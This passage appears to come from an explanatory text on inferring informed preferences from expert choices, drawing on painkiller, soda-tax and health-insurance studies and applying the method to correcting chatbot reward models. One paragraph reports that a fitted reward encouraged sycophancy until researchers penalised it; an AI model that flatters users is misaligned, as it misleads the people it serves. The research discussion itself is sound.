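The estimates describe the people in Nielsen's panel, who are not typical shoppers. In the same stores and weeks, store brands made up 70% of the acetaminophen tablets that panel members bought but 53% of those that all customers bought, according to the appendix by Bronnenberg and colleagues. The results extend to the whole country only if information would change other people's choices as much as it changes panel members' choices. The study also did not assign knowledge at random, as experiments with shop labels can.

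Bronnenberg and colleagues state limits on their conclusions about welfare. They count only the effects on what people choose and what it costs, although better-informed shoppers would eventually lead companies to change their advertising and products. They also assume that information doesn't change how much someone benefits from a product. This is doubtful for painkillers, because their placebo effects are known to depend on the brand. If believing in Bayer makes it work better, a shopper who learns that the store brand is equivalent may save four dollars but get less pain relief. That loss can't be measured from pharmacists' purchases, because pharmacists never held the belief.

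The remaining limit is that experts may have more than extra facts. In their 2014 working paper, Bronnenberg and colleagues treated experts' choices as approximating choice under perfect information, and listed only the other two limits. The published version adds that pharmacists also know which facts matter and how to use them to make a good decision, and that the data can't show which of these advantages explains their choices. Telling every shopper that Bayer is aspirin might therefore close only part of the gap between shoppers' choices and pharmacists'. "Misinformation" in this study includes poor reasoning as well as false beliefs, which makes it broader than the misinformation bias in the antibiotics example.

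## What must hold for informed choices to reveal utility

Purchase records show that pharmacists choose painkillers differently from other people. Researchers must make several further assumptions to attribute that difference to misinformation, and a developer who used experts' choices to correct a reward model would have to make the same ones.

### The model

Take two options, y and z, which could be two chatbot answers or two boxes of aspirin. Let Δu be the gap in informed utility between them, u(y) − u(z), and let Δb be the gap that false beliefs add for non-experts, b(y) − b(z). If choices follow the Bradley–Terry model, the log-odds of choosing y over z are

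Non-experts: Lₙ = Δu + Δb

Experts: Lₑ = Δu

Subtracting the experts' log-odds from the non-experts' leaves the bias:

Δb = Lₙ − Lₑ

In the antibiotics example, the log-odds of choosing the correct answer B are −0.6 for non-experts and 1 for experts. The difference is −1.6, which is a bias of 1.6 towards A. A developer could calculate this without knowing which answer is true.

Bronnenberg and colleagues write their shopping model in dollars. A household buys the national brand if it believes the brand is worth at least the extra price. An informed household follows the same rule but uses what the brand is really worth to it. The model doesn't specify why the two values differ, but Bronnenberg and colleagues suggest three possible reasons. A household may misjudge the product's quality, misjudge its risk of failure, or give weight to something irrelevant, such as packaging. For example, someone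 who values relief at $10 and wrongly thinks store-brand pills are 5 percentage points more likely to fail would pay up to 50 cents too much for Bayer. The weight given to packaging is still part of Δb, though it isn't a false belief in the ordinary sense.

A bias harms the household only if it changes what the household buys. If Bayer costs $4.30 more than the store brand, a shopper who thinks it is worth $3 more and one who knows it is worth $1 more both buy the store brand.

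### The assumptions behind the subtraction

The two equations leave out other reasons why experts and non-experts might choose differently. With those included, they become

Lₙ = sₙ(Δuₙ + Δbₙ + Δcₙ)

Lₑ = sₑ(Δuₑ + Δbₑ + Δcₑ)

Here Δc stands for circumstances such as price and shelf position, and s measures how consistently people choose the option that seems better to them. Someone with a very small s chooses almost at random. If s is 1 for both groups, the subtraction gives

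Lₙ − Lₑ = Δbₙ − Δbₑ + (Δuₙ − Δuₑ) + (Δcₙ − Δcₑ)

Only Δbₙ is the quantity sought, so the other terms have to be zero or cancel out.

Experts must know the relevant facts and have no other bias, so that Δbₑ is zero. If they partly share the false belief, the method underestimates the bias. Suppose the doctors in the antibiotics example still overrated A by 0.4. They would favour B by 0.6 instead of 1, and the developer would estimate the non-experts' bias at 1.2 instead of 1.6. Experts can also have biases that other people lack. A pharmacist who despises advertising might underrate Bayer, and the method would then count the pharmacist's error as part of other shoppers' bias. Collecting more choices from the same experts would not reveal either problem.

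Experts and non-experts with the same observed traits must also have the same informed utility. Otherwise the method treats a difference in taste as misinformation. Suppose patients dislike hedging more than doctors do, so their informed gap in favour of B is 0.7 and their bias is only 1.3. Their log-odds are still −0.6, so the developer would infer a bias of 1.6 and train the system towards doctors' tastes.

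Researchers have to hold income constant, among other traits, because richer households will pay more for the same gain in quality. Bronnenberg and colleagues also leave out choices such as cherry or orange flavour, where informed people can disagree. Placebo effects would make the true utilities of informed and misinformed shoppers differ too. If trusting Bayer gives a shopper $6 worth of extra relief for an extra $4.30, learning the truth and switching to the cheaper brand leaves her $1.70 worse off.

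The informed person must be choosing for herself. A doctor who takes an antibiotic for her own cold bears the side effects. But when she labels an answer for an AI company, she may be thinking of a typical patient, the company's guidelines or the risk of blame, so the log-odds of her labels may not equal her own Δu. How closely doctors' advice matches what they take themselves is an empirical question.

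Both groups must face the same options in the same circumstances, so that Δc cancels out. If pharmacists got a staff discount on store brands, they would buy more of them for a reason unrelated to knowledge. With chatbots, the circumstances include the question and why the person is asking it. A doctor with a cold may ask a more technical question than a patient would and get different answers to choose between. Her choice would then reveal little about the patient's bias.

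The last assumption is that both groups choose with equal randomness (sₙ = sₑ). This assumption is easy to overlook because developers usually fit the Bradley–Terry model to all raters together, and multiplying every score by the same number doesn't change their order. It matters much more when researchers subtract one group's log-odds from another's.

### The pharmacists' purchases in log-odds

The painkiller purchases can illustrate the method, although Bronnenberg and colleagues do not make this calculation. National brands made up 26% of the headache pills that the average household bought and about 9% of those that pharmacists' households bought.

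Average household: ln(0.26 / 0.74) = −1.046

Pharmacists: ln(0.09 / 0.91) = −2.314

Implied bias: −1.046 + 2.314 = 1.27

If all the assumptions hold, misinformation multiplies the odds of buying the national brand by about 3.6.

These are raw shares. With controls, Bronnenberg and colleagues estimate the national brands' share at 25.8% now and 11.7% if everyone were informed, which implies a bias of 0.96, about a quarter less than the raw shares imply. Log-odds are also very sensitive to small changes when shares are small. Using the 5% share found among the few pharmacists who lived alone would raise the implied bias to 1.90.

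To express the bias in money, researchers need a price coefficient, which measures how much price shifts the log-odds of buying. Suppose, as an invented example, that each extra dollar on the price of the national brand lowers everyone's log-odds of buying it by 0.8. The bias is then worth 1.27 / 0.8, or about $1.60. If the national brand costs $4.30 more, as Bayer did at CVS, pharmacists behave as if it were worth about $1.40 more than the store brand, and other households as if it were worth about $3 more. With a coefficient of 0.4, the bias would be worth about $3.20.

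Researchers can estimate the coefficient only if prices vary. In the example, pharmacists would choose the national brand for half of their purchases if it cost $1.40 more, so its informed value is $1.40. Researchers can't learn this value from how non-experts respond to prices, because non-experts compare the price with what they believe the brand is worth. In the simple model by Bronnenberg and colleagues, comparing informed and uninformed households at a single price shows which brand people buy too much of, but not how much they would gain from information.

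### When experts choose more consistently

Pharmacists may choose more consistently than other shoppers because they know what is in the pills. Suppose sₙ is 1 and sₑ is 1.5. The pharmacists' log-odds are then 1.5 times their informed gap, so the gap is −2.314 / 1.5 = −1.543. The implied bias is −1.046 + 1.543, or about 0.50, which is about 60% less than before. If sₑ is about 2.2, the implied bias is zero, and pharmacists and other shoppers would value the brand equally even though pharmacists buy it about a third as often.

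This can happen because both groups favour the store brand and more consistent choosers favour it more strongly. The method is less sensitive to s when experts and non-experts disagree about which option is better. In the antibiotics example, an sₑ of 1.5 would lower the informed gap from 1 to 0.67 and the bias from 1.6 to about 1.3, but the informed choice would be B whatever the value of s. Experts' choices are therefore more reliable evidence of which answer is better than of how large the difference is.

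Purchases of salt and sugar provide a rough check on whether pharmacists are generally more consistent shoppers. Store brands made up 60% of the average household's purchases of these staples. Someone who perceived the same values but chose 1.5 times as consistently would buy store brands about 65% of the time. Yet pharmacists and physicians differed from similar shoppers by only 0.2 percentage points, and the data rule out a difference of more than about 5 points. An sₑ of 1.5 for all products is therefore near the limit of what the evidence allows. Pharmacists might still be more consistent about medicines, which salt and sugar purchases can't test.

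The welfare model by Bronnenberg and colleagues allows informed and uninformed shoppers to differ in how randomly they choose. It assumes that informed shoppers value the brand at a fixed multiple of what others do. A multiple below 1 shrinks both the average value and the differences between shoppers, so price has more influence on informed shoppers' choices and they choose more consistently. With the invented price coefficient of 0.8 and a price difference of $4.30, a multiple of 0.73 reproduces the shares of 26% and 9%. Uninformed shoppers then overvalue the brand by about 80 cents on average, instead of the $1.60 found by assuming equal randomness. Both models fit the shares exactly, so purchases at a single price cannot be used to tell which is right.

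Price changes can help separate bias from differences in consistency if a dollar matters equally to both groups. Suppose an extra dollar lowers pharmacists' log-odds by 1.2 and other shoppers' by 0.8. Pharmacists are then 1.5 times as consistent as other shoppers. Dividing each group's log-odds by its own price coefficient removes this difference in scale and gives a bias of about 60 cents.

Chatbot answers usually have no price, so a developer would need another feature that both groups value equally and judge correctly. One candidate is spelling. If experts and non-experts compared clean answers with copies that contained spelling mistakes, the ratio of their log-odds would estimate sₑ / sₙ. This would work only if both groups disliked spelling mistakes equally and if their consistency about spelling carried over to medical content.

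### What unlimited choices leave undetermined

Even if every assumption holds and both groups supply unlimited choices, some features of informed utility remain unknown. This need not matter for training. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) calls a preference model identifiable if an infinite, exhaustive set of its comparisons contains enough information to infer a reward function equivalent to the true one in the behaviour it produces. This requires less than recovering utility itself.

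Comparisons leave one constant undetermined, the zero point of utility. If people compare only answers to the same question, each question has its own unknown constant. Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, illustrates this with a choice between keeping an engine and replacing it. He starts from known rewards and calculates what Direct Preference Optimization, a method that trains a system on comparisons without a separate reward model, would recover.

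| Engine | Choice | True reward | Recovered reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low mileage | Keep | 1.00 | 0.24 |
| Low mileage | Replace | −0.50 | −1.26 |
| High mileage | Keep | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| High mileage | Replace | −0.50 | −0.40 |

The recovered gaps between keeping and replacing are correct, at 1.5 for low mileage and 0.7 for high mileage. But keeping a high-mileage engine now appears slightly better than keeping a low-mileage one, when it is much worse. Similarly, a reward model could rank the answers to each medical question correctly without showing which questions the system answers well.

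Choices can identify the zero point if one option is worth zero by definition. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, study comparisons between sequences of actions. If people can also compare a sequence with an empty one, which has no reward, unlimited comparisons determine the reward of every possible step, assuming s is known.

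When s is unknown, the scale of utility is undetermined. Zhu (2026), in *Neural Evidence and Behavioural Welfare Economics*, points out that in models of this kind the strength of preferences and people's sensitivity to them affect choices only through their product. Log-odds of 1 could come from a large difference in utility and careless choices, or from a small difference and careful ones. Assuming that experts and non-experts choose with equal randomness puts them on the same scale, but a unit on that scale still has no fixed meaning outside the model.

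People's random errors reveal the relative sizes of the gaps in value between answers. If informed people always chose the better answer, their choices would show only the order of the answers. Under the Bradley–Terry model, people make more errors when two answers are close in value, so the error rate indicates how close they are. Skalse and colleagues prove that noisy comparisons of this form contain more information about rewards than error-free ones. They stress that this depends heavily on the exact form of the noise and acknowledge that people rarely fit such models perfectly.

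Choices between gambles can reveal the relative sizes of utility differences without that assumption. If someone prefers B for certain to an even chance of A or C, then B's utility for them is above the average of the other two. A full set of such choices determines the utility of every option, apart from the zero point and the scale. But few people choose between gambles on chatbot answers, so a developer would have to ask people to make these choices.

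Comparisons also identify differences in reward only among the options they cover, as Rawat notes. If people have compared A with B and B with C, adding the two gaps gives the gap between A and C. But if no comparisons link a new answer D to the others, its score depends on how the reward model generalises. The sophisticated-shopper approach likewise requires that both experts and non-experts have made the relevant choices, since experts' purchases of aspirin reveal nothing about the value of branded yogurt.

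### Why behaviour alone cannot identify mistakes

So far, the analysis has assumed that people's preferences and beliefs combine in a known way to produce their choices. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, ask what an observer could learn without that assumption. They describe a person by a reward function, which represents what the person wants, and a planner, which turns those wants into actions. The planner includes all the person's biases and false beliefs. The observer knows what the person would do in every situation and tries to infer both the reward function and the planner.

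Any reward function is provably compatible with any behaviour, because for any behaviour there is a possible planner (a way of turning wants into actions) that produces it whatever the person wants. Other pairs of planner and reward function fit too. Someone who always buys Bayer could want Bayer and be good at getting what they want, or want to avoid Bayer and be perfectly bad at avoiding it. More observations can't rule out the second explanation, since both fit even if the observer already knows what the person would do in every situation.

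Armstrong and Mindermann show that a preference for simple explanations does not rule out such absurd pairs. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that generates the explanation. The absurd pairs are among the simplest by this measure, at least in programming languages that can express a few basic operations briefly, because reversing both the person's wants and the planner adds almost nothing to the program. They also argue, but do not prove, that a reasonable explanation would be longer because it has to describe each bias in detail, such as why irrelevant numbers seem to influence what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine.

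One of their examples comes close to the sophisticated-shopper approach. Alice is playing poker against Bob. She has a very strong hand and matches his bet instead of folding. She may want to win the money and think, from the cards, that her hand is better. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win, and infer from his confidence that he has the one hand that beats hers. These opposite aims lead to the same action. In a footnote, Armstrong and Mindermann say that in practice we could tell which aim she had by watching what she does when she knows Bob's hand. Economists look at pharmacists' purchases for the same reason. But Armstrong and Mindermann add that we already make huge assumptions when we interpret other people's behaviour.

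If circumstances and randomness are the same for both groups, the painkiller example has two observed numbers, −1.05 for ordinary shoppers and −2.31 for pharmacists, but four unknowns, because each group has an informed gap and a bias. Assuming that pharmacists have no bias makes their informed gap −2.31, and assuming that ordinary shoppers share that gap makes their bias 1.27. The same figures would also fit if ordinary shoppers were unbiased and pharmacists underrated Bayer by 1.27, or if nobody was biased and the groups had different tastes.

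Assuming that experts have no bias therefore separates preferences from mistakes, and the assumption of shared informed utility extends the result to non-experts. Armstrong and Mindermann call such assumptions normative because they encode beliefs about what people are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. Nobody can deduce these assumptions from observed behaviour alone, but Armstrong and Mindermann suggest that a few minimal ones might allow researchers to infer the rest from enough data.

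Other evidence can support part of the assumption about experts. Chemists can check that two brands of aspirin contain the same dose, and a quiz can test whether pharmacists know the ingredient. But if a pharmacist knows all this and still pays extra for Bayer, neither test can show whether she likes the brand or is making a mistake.

According to Zhu, brain scans might help to distinguish a smoker who is following a stable plan from one who is reacting to cues, even if both make the same choices. But scans could not determine whether a smoker's long-term or short-term desires should count as his or her welfare.

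## Predicting choices at full knowledge from a knowledge score

To subtract experts' choices from other people's, researchers need a group of experts large enough to study. Even the painkiller study included few pharmacists, and many questions have no matching profession. But because knowledge comes in degrees, researchers can instead give everybody a quiz, estimate how choices change as scores rise, and predict what each person would choose with a specialist's score.

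Allcott, Lockwood and Taubinsky (2019) made this prediction for sugary drinks in *Regressive Sin Taxes, with an Application to the Optimal Soda Tax*. They predict the choices of a "counterfactual normative consumer", who has the real shopper's tastes but a nutritionist's knowledge and perfect self-control.

An unhealthy purchase need not be a mistake. As Allcott, Lockwood and Taubinsky explain in *Should We Tax Sugar-Sweetened Beverages?* (2019), an overview of the same research, someone may know the risks of a drink and still find it worth having. The researchers want to measure only the harm people do to themselves and fail to take into account, which economists call an internality. They consider two causes: not knowing about the harm and giving too little weight to the future.

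### The purchases and the survey

The purchases come from Nielsen's household panel, which also supplied the painkiller data. The average household bought 156 litres of sugary drinks a year, counting fizzy drinks, sports drinks and bottled iced tea but not pure fruit juice or diet drinks.

In October 2017, 20,640 adults in 18,159 of these households completed a survey. It included 28 questions from a standard nutrition questionnaire, such as which of three yogurts has the least sugar. The average respondent got 70% right. The 24 dietitians and nutritionists among the respondents averaged 92%, so Allcott and colleagues used 0.92 as the score of an informed consumer.

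To measure self-control, they asked people how much they agreed that they drink sugary drinks "more often than I should". "Definitely" scores 0 and "not at all" scores 1, with two answers in between. To measure taste, they asked how much people would enjoy each of seven kinds of drink if health didn't matter. They also asked how important staying healthy was to people.

Households in the bottom tenth for nutrition knowledge bought more than twice as many sugary drinks as those in the top tenth. Some of that gap could come from taste or income, so the researchers estimated how purchases vary with the two scores among households that gave similar answers about taste and health and had similar income, education, and other characteristics.

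### From a score to a prediction

The regression gives a slope for each score. Raising the knowledge score from 0 to 1 lowers the natural logarithm of purchases by 0.854, and raising the self-control score from 0 to 1 lowers it by 0.825. The prediction for a household is then

ln(predicted purchases) = ln(actual purchases) − 0.854 × (0.92 − knowledge) − 0.825 × (1 − self-control)

For someone with the average scores of 0.70 for knowledge and 0.77 for self-control, the knowledge term is 0.188 and the self-control term is 0.190. Applying either term alone lowers predicted purchases by about 17%, and applying both lowers them by 31%. Allcott and colleagues get the same 31% when they average over households. Poorer people score lower on both measures, so the predicted fall is 37% for households with incomes below $10,000 and 27% for those above $100,000.

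The formula takes only the quiz score from the dietitians, not their purchases. It starts from what each household actually buys, so a family that loves cola still buys plenty of it in the prediction. This is an advantage over copying the experts, whose tastes may be unusual. But the prediction depends on the slope relating purchases to quiz scores among ordinary shoppers, and that slope has to reflect the effect of knowledge on purchases.

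### Taste or knowledge?

Someone who cares about her health may read about nutrition and also avoid sugary drinks. She would have a high knowledge score and buy few sugary drinks even if nothing she read had changed her mind. The method works only if, among households with the same recorded tastes and characteristics, those who know more would not have wanted fewer sugary drinks without that knowledge. Allcott and colleagues call this assumption the key weakness of their approach.

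One way to check whether unrecorded differences between households distort the slope for knowledge is to remove the controls for recorded differences and see how much the slope changes. It rises from 0.854 to 0.939 without the controls for age, race, household size and work, and hardly changes without those for county. If these recorded differences matter so little, unrecorded ones may matter little too.

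This is only mildly reassuring. When the researchers dropped the controls for taste, the importance of health, income and education together, the slope rose to 1.187. These controls are most like the unrecorded differences that could bias the slope, and they account for more than a quarter of the uncontrolled slope. A rating from 0 to 10 is a crude measure of how much someone likes cola, so a better one might shrink the slope further. The full regression explains only 28.5% of the variation in purchases, and the researchers say the test can't settle the matter.

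The problem also arises with painkillers. As the soda researchers point out, if two brands of aspirin were identical, nobody would need pharmacists to show that paying extra is a mistake. If the brands might differ, the painkiller study needs the same assumption about taste, though that assumption could fail much more easily with cola.

Teaching people about nutrition would be a more direct test. According to a review that Allcott and colleagues cite, such lessons have had limited effects on sugary drink consumption. Knowledge may matter less than the slope suggests, or the lessons may have been incomplete or people may have forgotten them.

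### Why self-control needs a different argument

If a shopper buys cola because she doesn't know what it does to her, we can say she would choose differently by her own standards once she knew. That argument doesn't work for a shopper who knows everything a dietitian knows, buys a cola at three o'clock and regrets it by evening. To call her purchase a mistake, researchers have to decide that her view in the evening counts for more than her view at three.

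Allcott and colleagues acknowledge that a policymaker could give some weight to both views, but in their estimates they treat what people say they should drink as the standard. Experts can't supply this standard, because a dietitian may also drink more than she thinks she should. The researchers therefore set the benchmark for self-control at the answer "not at all" instead of at the dietitians' average.

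The question is also a poor measure of self-control. Someone who never drinks soda will answer "not at all" even if she has little self-control, so the answer correlates with purchases partly because it reflects how much soda people drink. And people may say they "should" drink less when they mean they would like to live differently if they had more money or time.

Answers about self-control also depend on knowledge. When the researchers let the two scores interact, the slope for knowledge was about 1.1 among people who said they did not drink too much at all, and about 0.2, indistinguishable from zero, among those who said they definitely did. They suggest that people may need to know about the harm before they can believe they should drink less. The interaction barely changes the estimate of total bias, but it makes it hard to trust how that estimate is divided between ignorance and weak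 will.

### The money value of the bias

The researchers express the bias in money as the price cut that would raise an unbiased person's purchases by as much as the bias does. If the bias raises purchases by 15%, and a 1% price cut raises them by 1.5%, the bias is equivalent to a 10% price cut.

They estimated how purchases respond to price using supermarket chains' discounts. A chain tends to change a drink's price in all its stores at once, and chains do this at different times. When Safeway discounts Gatorade, people who usually buy Gatorade there face a lower price for reasons that have little to do with how much they want it. A 1% rise in price lowered purchases by about 1.4%.

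For the average person, the bias of 0.378 in log purchases is equivalent to 0.378 / 1.39, or 27% of the price. At a price of 3.63 cents per ounce, that is about 1 cent per ounce. Allcott and colleagues report 0.91 cents because they give more weight to households whose purchases respond most to price.

They repeated the analysis with what people said they drank, which includes drinks bought away from home. The predicted fall was larger, at 37%, and the bias increased to 2.14 cents. The slope for knowledge hardly changed (0.94), while the slope for self-control more than doubled (1.97). People reported their drinking and their self-control in the same survey, so someone who had just had a bad week might have exaggerated both their drinking and their lack of self-control.

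The optimal tax depends on more than the bias. The researchers add 0.85 cents per ounce for medical costs that fall on other people. They also give extra weight to the benefit for poorer people, who are more biased, and subtract an amount because poorer people drink more of the taxed drinks and would pay more of the tax. The result is 1.42 cents per ounce, or 39% of the average price. The table shows how the optimal tax changes with the assumptions about bias.

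| Assumption | Optimal tax (cents per ounce) |
|---|---|
| Main estimate | 1.42 |
| Consumption as people report it | 2.13 |
| Self-control bias twice as large | 1.93 |
| Self-control bias half as large | 1.16 |
| Bias from lack of knowledge only | 1.00 |
| No bias | 0.41 |

Allcott and colleagues give a range of 1 to 2.1 cents. The low end assumes that nobody has a self-control problem, so a reader who rejects the argument about the evening self can still accept a tax of about 1 cent. All these figures assume that income tax stays as it is. If the government also redesigned income tax to suit the model, the main estimate would drop to 0.41 cents.

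### What employees knew about their health plans

The soda study takes people's tastes as given and estimates their mistakes. But researchers who ignore mistakes can also get the tastes wrong. *Health Insurance for "Humans"* (Handel and Kolstad, 2015) shows this by linking employees' health plan choices and medical claims to a survey of what they knew.

The employer had more than 50,000 staff and offered two health plans, which covered the same doctors and treatments. One cost more up front but paid most of the bills in a year when they were high. The other was cheaper but had a high deductible, the amount a patient pays before the insurance does. Many employees chose the expensive plan, although the cheaper one would have saved them a good deal on average, with little risk of a large loss. An economist who assumes that these employees understood both plans has to conclude that they strongly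 dislike risk.

In the working paper, Handel and Kolstad (2013) report that about 20% of employees wrongly thought the expensive plan gave access to more doctors and treatments, and another 30% weren't sure. Both groups were much more likely to choose it. Employees with the false belief gave up $2,267 more by choosing the expensive plan than those who knew the truth. Without the survey, a model would treat that belief as a taste for safety, much as a reward model treats the belief about antibiotics as a taste for answer A.

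The researchers describe risk aversion by the largest loss the average employee would accept on tails in a coin toss that pays $1,000 on heads. Someone who didn't mind risk would accept a loss of up to $1,000.

| What the model includes | Largest acceptable loss | Welfare loss from risk if only the cheaper plan remained |
|---|---|---|
| Plan choices and medical costs only | $367 | $511 |
| The same, plus inertia | $812 | $148 |
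| The same, plus survey measures of knowledge and hassle | $913 | $62 |

Inertia here means staying in last year's plan out of habit, which the researchers measured by comparing new employees with existing ones. Most of the change in the acceptable loss comes from inertia, which an economist could measure without asking anyone what they knew. The last step raises the acceptable loss only from $812 to $913, but in the type of model the researchers use, that implies a coefficient of risk aversion about 60% lower, and the estimated harm from removing the expensive plan falls by more than half.

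The employer later removed it. A high deductible exposes people to risk but also discourages them from using care they don't need. With the baseline estimate of risk aversion, the change is worthwhile only if a 1% rise in the price of care cuts its use by at least 0.28%. With the survey measures, the threshold is 0.178%. A well-known experiment by the research organisation RAND found a reduction of about 0.18%, so measuring knowledge could reverse the decision. But this assumes that the care people would give up is worth nothing to them. If they value it at what they would have to pay for it under the cheaper plan, the threshold with the survey measures rises to 0.258%, above RAND's estimate.

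The survey also measured how much time and trouble people expected from each plan. This is harder to interpret than a false belief about doctors. If the paperwork really is worse, an informed employee would still count it, so the researchers calculated welfare both with and without it. Employees also took the survey after choosing, and people may learn more about the plan they already have, so Handel and Kolstad ran several checks for this. They warn that the direction of the result is specific to this employer. Where false beliefs favour the riskier plan, correcting for them would make people look more averse to risk.

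### Near the top of the scale

Predictions at full knowledge are least reliable where few people have full knowledge. The soda benchmark of 0.92 is about 1.5 standard deviations above the average score, so the regression slope is estimated mostly from people who score well below it. The regression assumes that each extra correct answer lowers purchases by about 3%, whether it is a person's tenth or twenty-sixth. Allcott and colleagues plotted purchases against scores and found a nearly linear relation, but the plot covers scores only up to about 0.9. If correct answers after the twenty-third had no effect, raising the average person's score to the benchmark would cut their purchases by about 10% instead of 17%.

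The benchmark comes from only 24 people. If their scores vary as much as everybody else's, a 95% confidence interval for their true average runs from about 0.86 to 0.98, and the cut from better knowledge could be anywhere from 13% to 21%. The formula also gives an odd result for anyone who scores higher than the dietitians. It implies that a person with a perfect score and perfect self-control should drink 7% more soda.

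A dietitian also knows much that 28 multiple-choice questions can't test. A keen amateur may get 26 of them right, and the method then treats them both as equally informed. Many of the questions are about salt, fibre or fat, which have little to do with soda. The insurance survey is better because its questions were about the facts the choice depended on, such as whether the plans covered the same doctors. Combining its knowledge questions into a single index changed the acceptable loss only slightly, from $913 to $924.

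Lucky guesses and careless answers make the slope too flat, because they mix people who know little with people who know a lot. The soda researchers assume that the knowledge score has no such error, noting that people who take the questionnaire twice get similar scores (a correlation of 0.89). In the simplest case, correcting for a reliability of 0.89 would raise the slope from 0.854 to 0.96 and the predicted cut from 17% to 19%.

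Errors in the other measures can bias the estimate in the opposite direction. In some households, two adults answered the survey and rated each other's self-control. The researchers used the second person's answers to correct for random error in the first's. This raised the slope for self-control from 0.825 to 1.408 and lowered the slope for knowledge to 0.659, which reduces the estimated cut from better knowledge to about 13%. When they left out self-control, the slope for knowledge was 1.030 and the cut was 20%.

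## Building a corrected reward model from expert choices

A developer who wants to correct a reward model is in much the same position as the economists who studied painkillers. Ordinary labels are plentiful, but few choices come from people who know the facts. The developer has to estimate the bias from the few comparisons experts have made, then use that estimate to correct the rest.

### Subtracting the bias

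The following procedure applies the subtraction of log-odds to reward models. It is derived from the assumptions behind that subtraction and does not describe a tested system. Its numbers extend the invented antibiotics example.

1. Collect ordinary labels on a large number of answer pairs, and expert choices on a small number of the same pairs.
2. Fit a model to each group's choices. For every pair that both groups compared, this gives an ordinary gap Lₙ and an expert gap Lₑ.
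3. Score each answer on a feature f that might carry the bias, such as assertiveness, and estimate how much Lₙ − Lₑ changes with the difference in f between the two answers. Call this slope κ.
4. Where only ordinary labels exist, subtract the predicted bias:

corrected gap = Lₙ(y, z) − κ[f(y) − f(z)]

Suppose the confident answer A is one unit more assertive than the hedged answer B. Experts favour B by 1 and ordinary raters favour A by 0.6, so κ is 1 + 0.6 = 1.6. Now take two replies to a question about a cough, C and D, which no expert has compared. C is half a unit more assertive than D, and ordinary raters favour C by 0.2. The predicted bias towards C is 1.6 × 0.5 = 0.8, so the corrected gap in favour of D is −0.2 + 0.8 = 0.6. The share of people predicted to choose D rises from 45% to 65%, and training now pushes the chatbot towards D.

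The easiest way to get both groups to compare the same answers is to start with pairs the experts have already chosen between, since ordinary labels are cheap. If a doctor asks a chatbot about her own cold and picks one of two replies, the developer can show the same two replies to a few hundred raters.

Step 2 fails when each pair has only one or two expert choices, because if both choices are for B, the estimated log-odds are infinite. The developer can avoid this by jointly fitting a single model that predicts expert choices from u alone and ordinary labels from u + κf, so that expert choices on all pairs help to estimate κ. After training, the developer keeps u and discards κf.

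On a pair that experts have compared, subtracting all of Lₙ − Lₑ from Lₙ gives Lₑ, so the ordinary labels contribute nothing. Those labels help only on other pairs, and only if the bias is simpler than the preferences. For example, hundreds of details may make one answer about colds better than another, but a few features may be enough to predict the raters' error if most of it comes from one false belief.

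The subtraction is easiest when the reward consists of named parts. Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026) built such a reward in *From Constitutions to Control*. They turned Anthropic's description of how its Claude AI models should behave into a rubric of 329 items, such as overstating certainty, and used 89 of them. A language model scores each answer on every item used, and the reward is a weighted sum of the scores. The researchers fitted the weights to rankings by language models, found that the resulting reward encouraged sycophancy, and changed it to penalise sycophancy instead. Systems trained on the new reward were much less sensitive to users' stated opinions, even on topics left out of training.

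Gaebler and colleagues relied on their own judgment in deciding to penalize sycophancy. Expert choices could instead determine the direction and size of such a change. For each rubric item, κ would be the weight fitted to ordinary labels minus the weight fitted to expert choices.

One slope per feature may be too simple, however. Oprea and Bâra (2026), in *Preference learning in shades of gray*, added measures of length, refusal, toxicity and the similarity between question and answer to reward models. The models' scores for telling chosen answers from rejected ones rose from below 0.74 to as much as 0.84, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The features had weak effects separately, but their interactions influenced what the models learned. If misinformation also works through combinations of features, a developer would need more expert choices to estimate its effect.

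### What 100 expert choices can establish

The standard error of a gap measured in log-odds is 1/√(np(1 − p)), where n is the number of choices and p is the share choosing B. It is about 0.02 for 10,000 ordinary labels with p near 35%, and about 0.23 for 100 expert choices with p near 73%.

Nearly all the uncertainty about the bias therefore comes from the expert data. The 95% confidence interval around the estimate of 1.6 runs from about 1.2 to 2.0, and another million ordinary labels would hardly narrow it. The developer would need about 11,500 expert choices to measure the experts' gap as precisely as the raters'.

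For replies C and D, the interval around the corrected gap of 0.6 runs from about 0.4 to 0.8, provided the bias is proportional to assertiveness. So 100 experts are enough to show which reply should win, but not to estimate the gap precisely. The precision also depends on which pairs the experts compare. If their pairs differed by only half a unit of assertiveness and the same share chose the better answer, the standard error of κ would double to about 0.45.

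A developer could train on the experts' choices alone. The raters' false beliefs would then not affect the reward model, and the developer wouldn't have to estimate the bias or guess which features it affects. But 100 choices cover at most 100 pairs, and a reward model has to score answers to almost any question.

In *ABC-Align*, Frankel, Zhu and colleagues (2026) work out how much a large set of cheap labels from a language model can add to a small set of trusted labels from people. The same mathematics fits a reward model trained on ordinary labels and a small group of experts. They start from prediction-powered inference, which compares the cheap and trusted labels on the pairs that have both, then uses the average difference to correct what the cheap labels imply for all the other pairs. The result is right on average however biased the cheap labels are, as long as the trusted pairs are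 a random sample of all pairs. Trusted pairs built from doctors' own questions would not meet this condition, because those questions would not be a random sample of patients' questions.

With n trusted labels and unlimited ordinary ones, this method cannot reduce the variance of each training step below σ²(1 − ρ²)/n, where σ² is the variance due to a single trusted label and ρ is the correlation between what the trusted and ordinary labels imply for the same pair. If ρ is 0.5, unlimited ordinary labels reduce the variance as much as increasing the number of trusted labels from 100 to 133. If ρ is 0.9, the equivalent increase is from 100 to 526. Such a high correlation seems unlikely for preferences, since even the informed people in the antibiotics example split 73 to 27.

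Frankel and colleagues get below this floor by leaving some of the bias in place. They give the trusted labels a weight a between 0 and 1, which removes a fraction a of the bias. The best weight is

a = B² / (B² + S/n)

where B is the size of the bias. If we apply the formula to a single gap, with a bias of 1.6 and a standard error of 0.23 for the experts, the best weight is 98%. With a bias of 0.1, it would be 16%, and the developer should rely mostly on the ordinary raters. Of course, the developer doesn't know B and has to estimate it from the same few experts, and 100 of them can't distinguish a bias of 0.1 from zero. The algorithm in *ABC-Align* estimates the weight during training. In a test with one unbiased and one biased source of cheap labels, it settled close to the best available weight for both.

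### Weighting raters by expertise

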